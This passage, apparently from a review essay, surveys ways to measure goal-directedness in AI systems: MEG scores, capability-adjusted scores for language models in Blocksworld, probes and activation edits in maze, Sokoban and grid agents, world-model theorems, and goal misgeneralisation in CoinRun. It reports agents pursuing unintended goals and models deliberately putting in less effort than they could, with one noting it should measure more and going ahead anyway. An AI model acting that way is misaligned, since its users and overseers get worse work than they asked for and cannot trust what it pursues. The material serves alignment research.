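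The choice of descriptions can even reverse the conclusion. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device when the only agents considered were ones that kept a single goal throughout. When the researchers allowed the agents to change goals occasionally, the odds for the same path became more than 100 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

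The complexity penalty involves a similar choice. A device description can be any computer program, including one that contains a planner and a goal, so the best device description can never score worse than the best agent description by more than the penalty for including such a planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. However, almost everything might then look like an agent, because the time agent descriptions spend planning would not be penalised, so they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. They accept that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge as well as on the system.

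### Predictive gain over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but does not use a rival "device" description. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function than by guessing at random. In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other.

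The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. Here it has three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D), and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). The position influences the move, and both influence the result.

The researcher then proposes a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. MEG avoids Shah's problem because this function depends on T and does not refer directly to the move. If the function could refer to the system's own actions, every policy without randomness would get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. Avoiding the problem also depends on choosing outcomes that do not record every move.

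The next step is to work out how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A perfect mouse would always go to the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, the method therefore finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. The measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each move. Taking the most random policy avoids any assumption about the mouse beyond its level of success. For a single decision, this policy has the form

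P_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of move d when the cheese is at s. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to do what is worst for the proposed goal.

Finally, the method finds the β that best predicts what the actual mouse does and compares the prediction with chance. With n possible moves, the score for a policy π is

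MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ln P_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)].

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The model predicts a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the model could predict every move with certainty, and the score would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. The same calculation covers other mice:

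| Probability of going to the cheese | Average utility | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.0 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | ln 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −ln 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.0 | −1.0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same score, 0.19, as one that seeks it 80 per cent of the time, because the utility function predicts both equally well once β changes sign. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that doing so badly is as unlikely to be an accident as doing so well. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can give a negative score to every policy that does worse than chance. The sign seems worth keeping for most practical purposes, since people who ask whether a system pursues a goal usually also want to know whether it is working towards that goal or against it.

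The score does not depend on the units of utility. Doubling the utilities, so that the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, halves the best-fitting β and leaves the predictions unchanged. But the score grows with the number of choices, because a mouse has more opportunities to show that its success is not due to chance. Ten separate two-way choices allow a maximum of about 6.9. A higher score can therefore result from a longer test rather than a more goal-directed mouse.

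### Mazes without cheese, and mazes with two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, challenge the measure with difficult cases. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so every strategy works equally well and nobody can distinguish random wandering from an optimal search for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes.

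The formula gives a different result. Without cheese, the utility is −1 for both moves, so the predicted probability of each is e^−β / (e^−β + e^−β) = ½ for every β. The score is ln ½ − ln ½ = 0, even for a mouse that always turns left. With the black hole, the utility is +1 for both moves and the score is again 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero for the empty maze in a footnote, but object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed" towards the cheese. That is true, but 0 is also the lowest possible score, and a mouse that flips a coin gets it too, so the measure doesn't count any of these behaviours as directed towards the cheese.

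A score of zero doesn't settle whether a system is goal-directed. A hungry mouse that searches every corridor of an empty maze scores 0 for cheese, and so does a mouse that has no interest in cheese. The chemist looking for a nonexistent element raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. More evidence is often easy to get. An experimenter can put cheese in the maze, or can score the hungry mouse on how many different corridors it visits, if the causal model records this. In the black-hole case, a mouse that always takes the longer route might reveal a preference for arriving late, but only if the model includes arrival time. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

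Their example of two mice racing for the same cheese raises a different difficulty, because MEG needs a causal diagram without cycles. Each mouse can watch the other and choose its next move accordingly, so the best move for each depends on what the other will do. For example, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. These dependencies form a cycle in the diagram. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

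This limits how widely researchers can use the measure, which matters for AI agents that work with people and with one another. It is a weaker reason to think there is nothing to measure. If the second mouse follows a fixed rule for reacting to the first, a researcher can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and apply MEG as before. The problem arises when each mouse keeps changing its rule in response to the other.

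### How finely to describe a goal

A mouse that goes to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger. It may want to eat now or to store the cheese for later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another condition to a goal, and that it is hard to say in general whether the behaviour is directed at the goal with or without that condition. This is their main reason for thinking that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

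An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows this difficulty. In CliffWorld, a windy grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without ending up on a cliff, they widened the goal from one square to as many as four and worked out the best policy for each version. As the goal got wider, the policy's score for the true reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when they instead used whichever utility function best predicted the policy. That function rewarded only the goal squares nearest to the agent, a narrower goal that nobody had specified, because those were the squares the agent went to.

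They also prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if a mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for getting the cheese will be at least as high as its score for relieving its hunger, even if it cares only about relieving its hunger.

Further experiments can often settle such questions. If the experimenter blocks the nearest goal square and the agent goes on to the next one, the narrow description was wrong. If the mouse ignores cheese after a large meal of something else, it was probably just hungry before, not devoted to cheese. Arghal and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's (2016) result that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. The result requires strong assumptions,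 including that the agent sees everything relevant and maximises its utility perfectly, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents satisfy them. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that the inference becomes less certain when the agent's internal picture of the world is inaccurate or when conditions change.

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests that the ambiguity shrinks as systems become more complex. An engineer could connect the same simple device to a water tank or a train, so very little about the device itself makes its states about temperature. With each addition, such as eyes, some knowledge of geography or the ability to buy its own fuel, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes.

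Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a system has no single goal-directedness score independent of the outcomes and environments we consider, but that doesn't make the scores a matter of opinion. A mouse may score 0.69 when it chooses between food and no food, and 0 when it chooses between cheddar and brie. Both scores are facts about how it chooses, and two observers who run the same tests with the same variables should get the same numbers. Similarly, speed depends on a frame of reference, but we can measure it objectively once we have chosen one.

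Rajcic and Søgaard cite Dennett's view that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid, and they take it to mean giving up objective measurement. Dennett, however, held that although rival interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, it is then an objective fact that they do. He used the phrase "in the eye of the beholder" for a view of belief that he wanted to reject. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is stronger against the probabilities in *Agents and Devices*, where the observer's prior assumptions affect the answer. They accept the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents, but this would still require a criterion for recognising such behaviour.

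### Allowing for what a system can do

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 80 per cent of the time may be half-hearted, or it may be doing its best with a poor sense of smell. MEG can distinguish these cases only if the researcher knows what the mouse smells. If the causal model includes only the position of the cheese, the mouse scores 0.19 in either case. If the model also includes the smell, and the mouse always follows a smell that is right 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.69, because its moves are perfectly predictable from what it perceives. Researchers usually have no list of what a language model can perceive or work out.

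Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Let R be the system's return, or total reward, on a task. Let R_0 be the return from acting at random, and R_c the return from the best policy available to a system with the same relevant capabilities. Then

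GD = (E[R] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0]).

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what it can do. With utilities of +1 and −1, the mouse with a good nose could average 1 but averages only 0.6, so it scores 0.6. The mouse with the poor nose also averages 0.6, but that is the most it could average, so it scores 1. A mouse with a good nose that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.6, so this measure, unlike MEG, preserves the sign. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capabilities might also deal with cases such as the black hole, but the formula gives no score there, because every policy has the same return and the result is 0 divided by 0.

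Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a text-based version of Blocksworld, an environment in which an agent stacks blocks, here between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error of about 10 per cent of the block's height. In the Information Gathering task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The researchers also tested its measuring ability separately, by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then used its errors on this separate task to simulate thousands of towers and estimate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well in the full task.

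As an invented example, suppose that with four blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17. Suppose also that measuring errors would reduce the model's average to 16.8 even if it tried its best. If its actual towers average 16.2, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. The score does not penalise the model for the 0.2 centimetres between 16.8 and 17.

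The other tasks followed the same plan. In Cognitive Effort, the model knew each block's height and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance at each step that its action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. A final task combined all of this with noisy measurement.

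The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead anyway with a poor arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it still performed far below its ability.

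Longer prompts might have explained the drop, because language models often do worse as their input grows. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. They also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower and measured how far each model would rebuild it. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait of a model, at least within Blocksworld.

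The method assumes that a model tries about as hard as it can on the small tasks and understands how they fit together in the large one. A model that made little effort on any task would look less capable, and therefore more goal-directed, than it was. The score also measures only pursuit of the instructed goal. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity, which is a different failing from pursuing no goal at all. The models are from early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the agents in use at the end of 2026, although the method applies to them as well.

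Arghal and colleagues accounted for ability more simply in their grid worlds, by changing the grid without changing its difficulty. Their agent chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser, which could mean that it was less able or that it was trying less. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that merely favoured one corner, as the trained mouse partly did, would have done worse on some of these versions.

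They also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. We would expect these detours if the agent's utility function included a small bonus for keys, but also if the agent wanted only to reach the goal and sometimes misjudged what it needed to get there.

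## Goals represented inside the system

A *realist* about goals thinks that something inside an agent determines whether it values a useless key or has only misjudged what it needs. On this view, a system has a goal only if some part of it represents an outcome and guides its actions towards it. The searching mouse meets this condition because of its stored coordinates, but the marble in the bowl does not because nothing in it represents the lowest point.

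To meet the condition, something must both represent the cheese and steer the mouse. A picture of cheese on the mouse's back fails because it doesn't affect where the mouse goes. A corridor that leads a blind mouse to the cheese also fails, because it doesn't represent anything.

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea uses two terms to distinguish this view from the behavioural one. *Outcome-directedness* is a behavioural tendency to bring something about. *Goal-directedness*, in his stricter usage, requires real internal representations that the system uses to work out what to do. In these terms, MEG and all other tests based on the intentional stance measure outcome-directedness.

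### Unity of purpose

Shea's main argument in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025) is that realist accounts of agents usually don't require an agent's goals to work together. A realist can identify one representation of a goal and then another without anything in the account ensuring that the two are coherent. The intentional stance already requires some coherence, because anyone who takes it has to find beliefs and desires that make sense of the system's behaviour as a whole, and there are none to find if the system keeps undoing its own work.

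Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. The guest has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. A guest who keeps changing which goal to sacrifice for the other may end up with little of either, however well they calculate each step. A coding agent could fail in the same way if it represented both "all tests pass" and "change as few lines as possible". It might add a fix, delete it to keep the change small, and then add it again when a test failed.

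Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as a second dimension of agency, alongside mechanisms for representing goals and working out how to reach them. He thinks the need for coherence grows as those other mechanisms become more complex, because a system with more goals and longer plans has more ways to undermine its own goals. He doesn't require perfect coherence, since people are often incoherent too. Designers could build such mechanisms in or rely on training to produce them.

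This seems right about agents but is less convincing as a condition for having a goal at all. The searching mouse has only one target, so it has nothing to reconcile, but the target's coordinates still guide it.

### Reading, predicting and editing

Researchers look for a represented goal in a neural network by examining its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. They can gather three kinds of evidence, which differ in strength.

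The weakest evidence that a network represents a goal comes from reading its activations. Researchers train a *probe*, a separate model, to recover some fact from the activations, such as the position of the cheese in a maze. If the probe succeeds on new mazes, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Some of it may be left over from the input picture of the maze. A powerful probe may also compute the position itself from other information in the activations. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the probe small or by comparing it with a probe trained only on the raw input.

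The evidence is stronger if the decoded goal also predicts what the system does, especially its mistakes. Suppose the probe's estimate of the cheese's position is two squares too far left, and the mouse walks to that spot. We would expect this if the mouse were following the representation, but a confusing picture could also have caused the two errors separately.

The strongest evidence that a representation guides behaviour comes from editing it while leaving the input unchanged. Reading information from a representation and using it to predict behaviour is not enough, because something else could be driving the behaviour. A car's fuel gauge predicts how far it will go, for example, but pushing the needle up does not make the car go further. If editing one part of the system sends the mouse to the place that part now indicates, that part helps guide the mouse. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and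 its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one.

Any large edit to a network may disturb its behaviour, so researchers compare the edit's effect with that of a random edit of the same size and check that the behaviour changes in the predicted direction. An edit that fails to produce the predicted change is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

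### Cheese channels and box plans

In 2023, Mini and colleagues edited the trained mouse and believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy network. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active around the position of the cheese.

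They then ran the network on a second maze and copied only the activations of those 11 channels into its run on the first. They looked at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right-hand corner. Across 200 mazes, copying the activations changed the most likely move at that square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves largely through information about the cheese's position, though they also carry other information.

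Mini and colleagues could even redirect the mouse by raising a single number out of 32,768. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited number and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

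These edits may not have changed a goal. If the searching mouse had a map with the cheese marked on it and a separate instruction to go to the cheese, moving the mark would redirect the mouse without changing the instruction. The cheese channels may be like the mark on the map. An edit that made the mouse avoid the cheese while still locating it correctly would be better evidence of a separate goal. In a network like this, though, locating the cheese and being drawn to it may be the same computation.

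The network also illustrates Shea's point about competing goals. Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for walking distance. So the mouse chose between the cheese and the corner in a partly regular way, though not one that its designers would have chosen.

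Bush, Chung and colleagues later looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets without getting any of them stuck (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The network had no built-in planner. For each square of the board, they used probes to predict, from the network's internal activations, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes given only the raw board did far worse.

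Together, these readings formed routes across the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

To test whether the routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long path. They edited the activations to mark the short path as never to be taken and the start of the long path as the agent's next direction. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size had this effect in about 30 per cent of cases, with wide variation. Edits to the route of a box succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

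This is stronger evidence of guidance than the maze edits provide, but it concerns only how the agent reaches an outcome. The boxes still finished on their targets, and no edit gave the agent a different outcome to aim for. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network represents "boxes on targets" as a goal or has only learned to form routes that end there.

### A language model's picture of the grid

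Arghal and colleagues applied the same approach to the language model behind the instructed mouse. The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Some of the suboptimal moves might have been sensible for an agent with a wrong picture of the grid.

To recover that picture, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to name what was in a square, given these activations and the square's coordinates. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe that was itself a small neural network correctly identified the contents of 75.7 per cent of squares. A simpler linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent, which suggests that the model does not store the map in a simple form. The decoded maps usually marked the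 squares of the agent and the goal correctly, but they also marked several neighbouring squares and showed the walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off.

The prompt states where the goal is, so some trace of it should be expected to remain. The goal was also preserved better than the walls, perhaps because the model retained what mattered most for the task. Part of this difference may come from how the probe was trained. Each grid has only one goal square, and the researchers repeated these rare examples in the training data until they were as common as the rest. This makes a probe more likely to label a square as the goal when the evidence is unclear.

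Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. About 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on its decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the world, not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the model had information that the map lacked, which weakens this conclusion. The researchers suggest that the map loses information because it reduces an imprecise location to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more squares also tends to make more moves count as optimal.

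After the model had reasoned and was about to answer, the accuracy of the maps decoded by the probes fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, but information about the next move became clearer. A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not build a plan from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time with activations from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent with those from after. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, though it got all of the first five right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards choosing the next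 step.

These results are evidence from reading and predicting, and editing the activations added little. The researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into the original run. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But the first is close to giving the model a different grid, and the second is close to giving it a different answer, so neither shows which part of the model represents the goal.

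Some of the same researchers continued this work in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using a grid that contained a key and a locked door. They found a site in the activations that showed how settled the model was on a move, and edited the activations there to push it towards a particular move. This succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push. As Okcu and colleagues point out, this shows only that their edits failed to control the model, which may still use the information.

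Editing the model's written reasoning was far more effective. The researchers gave the model reasoning it had produced for a different decision, stopped it partway and forced it to choose. It gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and the move it had originally made on that grid 13 to 17 per cent. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when the probability was at least 0.95.

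Some of what guides an agent that reasons in writing is therefore in the text it writes. A realist could accept this, since the text is part of the running system. But the added sentence specified a move rather than an outcome. To show that the text contains a goal, an experimenter could change only the stated position of the goal square in the reasoning and check whether the model's moves lead to the new position from several starting points.

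### Sorting policies by their rewards

All these studies began with a particular outcome and looked for it inside the network. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead tried to classify a policy as goal-directed without knowing its goal. They proposed that a goal-directed policy looks like one optimised for a reward, particularly a *sparse* reward, which is close to zero almost everywhere and so takes foresight to reach.

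They generate policies in several ways, for example by picking one at random, or by picking a random reward and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | optimised for a reward) / P(π | random).

If half the policies are optimised and a classifier gives π a probability p of being optimised, the score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Optimised policies stayed less often and kept more states within reach.

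Xu and Rivera needed a substitute for reward in language models. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. "Sparse" copies learned from their prediction of one random token in each text, and "dense" copies learned from their predictions of every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two from their activations, and it also separated sparse from dense models trained on a different set of problems. It placed models that had learned from ten tokens per text between the sparse and dense ones.

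The classifier clearly detected something that carries over between datasets, but there is little reason to call it goal-directedness. Both versions had the same specified objective, predicting the text, and differed in how much of each text they learned from. Predicting a random token in the middle of a solution does not require a model to plan for a distant outcome. The classifier may have detected only a trace of how much training each version received, rather than anything about what the model pursues.

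Sparse reward is also a doubtful proxy for having a goal in the simpler environments. The learning thermostat earns its reward whenever the room is warm enough, and a mouse whose goal is to stay beside the cheese should stay there once it arrives. Conversely, a policy can collect a sparse reward at the end of a maze by following a chain of fixed habits. Xu and Rivera present their results as preliminary. Their evidence for a represented goal comes only from reading the model with a classifier, which detects how the model was trained.

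### What competence requires

Researchers can also draw conclusions about a system's internal structure without first finding a goal there, by proving that no system could perform well without a certain structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must contain a world model if it takes a goal as input and can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

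The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a mouse faces a door that opens on only some pushes. The experimenter gives it the goal of *either* turning left now and having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, *or* turning right now and having it open more than k times. The mouse can't control the door, so its best choice is the turn that is more likely to meet the goal. If the door opens on 80 per cent of pushes, a competent mouse turns right when k is 60 and left when k is 95, and it switches at around 80. By trying different values of k, the experimenter can work out how often the door opens from the mouse's turns, without watching the door.

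Let P be the true probability of some result and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals, and let δ be the agent's greatest shortfall, so that its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.03 for goals of up to 401. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals with a single immediate step, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat, which can keep a room warm by reacting to the current temperature without predicting anything.

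The theorem applies only to agents that see the whole state of an unchanging environment, choose without randomness and meet the standard on every goal in the set. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, agents that failed completely at some goals still yielded accurate models, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the model an observer can recover from them is less accurate.

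Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers random choices and incomplete views of the environment, and requires good performance only on average. It treats each prediction as a bet on whether something will happen. If the event has probability p, let m = |p − ½|, and let w be the probability that the agent bets the wrong way. Its proportional shortfall from the best possible success rate is

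δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For p = 0.9, this gives δ = 0.89w, so an agent with a shortfall below 9 per cent bets the wrong way at most about one time in ten. When an event is close to a coin flip, a wrong bet barely lowers performance, so an agent can perform well without identifying the better bet.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a mouse has seen somebody either bolt or unbolt a door that looks the same either way. The door will open with probability 0.1 if it was bolted and 0.9 if it was unbolted. If the two cases are equally common, a mouse that has forgotten what it saw wins half its bets, and a mouse that remembers wins 90 per cent. A mouse that does much better than half must therefore have kept some trace of the past. Nayebi stresses that such conclusions depend on the tasks, since an agent can do well on a test without keeping a distinction that the test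 never uses.

### A map without a destination

A system can have a world model without having a goal, as a program that forecasts storms models the weather without favouring any kind of weather. In these theorems the agent receives its goal as an input, and the proofs concern what it must know to achieve whichever goal it receives. What the mouse knows about the door is equally useful for keeping it open or shut.

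Richens and colleagues compare three calculations that relate an agent's policy, goal and world model. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inferring a goal from behaviour requires a policy and a world model. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal, so its user must already know which goal the agent is pursuing.

Such an agent also "contains" a model only in a weaker sense than a realist needs. According to Richens and colleagues, their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A table that listed a good move for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, even if no part of the table stood for the door. To show that an agent uses its model, researchers would still have to find the model inside it and edit it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban routes.

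The searching mouse needs both a map and the coordinates of a target. If it can reach many different targets, the theorems guarantee that its behaviour encodes something equivalent to the map. They do not establish where it would go if it were given no coordinates, or coordinates for somewhere other than the corner where it had always found cheese in training.

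## How training turns a reward into a learned goal

The trained mouse sometimes ran to the top right corner instead of the cheese, because heading there had been a good way to earn its reward in training.

Reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the rewards its behaviour earns. If two policies earn the same reward on every training case, the reward favours neither, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. The specified objective then leaves the learned goal *underdetermined*, meaning several goals fit everything that happened in training.

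### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, clearing the obstacles as skilfully as before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a model that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

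*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit of an unfamiliar level would only have failed to generalise its skills. The CoinRun agents kept their skills but used them to reach the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. Their reward was correct, since they received it only for getting the coin, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end.

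### How hard the reward pushes

A simplified agent shows how much a few such levels would help. At the start of each level, the agent follows the policy "go to the coin" with probability p and the policy "go right" with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts the log-odds, θ = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the two policies earn average rewards of R_coin and R_right, the agent's expected reward is

J = p R_coin + (1 − p) R_right.

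Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the gradient that training follows is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_coin − R_right).

Suppose both policies can finish every level. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both earn 1, and the gradient is zero whatever the value of p. An agent that goes to the coin 99 per cent of the time scores the same as one that does so 1 per cent of the time, so training changes neither. Now suppose the coin is elsewhere in 5 per cent of levels, and an agent following "go right" misses it in those levels. R_right falls to 0.95, and the gradient becomes 0.05p(1 − p), or 0.0125 at p = 0.5.

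This push is weak but always in the same direction. With a step size of 1, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 reaches p = 0.9 after about 270 updates. An agent that starts at p = 0.01 takes about 2,430, because p(1 − p) is tiny when the agent hardly ever tries the better policy. If training stops after 500 updates, the first agent goes to the coin in 95 per cent of levels and the second in 1.3 per cent. Their average rewards on the training levels are about 0.998 and 0.951, so a developer looking only at these scores might not notice that the agents had learned different things.

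A real network has no single parameter that switches between two policies, but a small change in its training levels can still change its behaviour. When researchers placed the coin at random in a few per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the resulting agents missed it much less often.

### When the reward makes no difference

The gradient is zero only on average, so chance can still change the agent's behavior. The simplest policy-gradient method strengthens whatever the agent has just done in proportion to the raw reward. From p = 0.5, one rewarded run to the coin raises p to 0.62, and one rewarded run to the right lowers it to 0.38. These changes to the log-odds cancel on average, but p still changes at random in any one training run. If training instead compares attempts with one another, as Xu and colleagues' method does, p doesn't change when every attempt succeeds.

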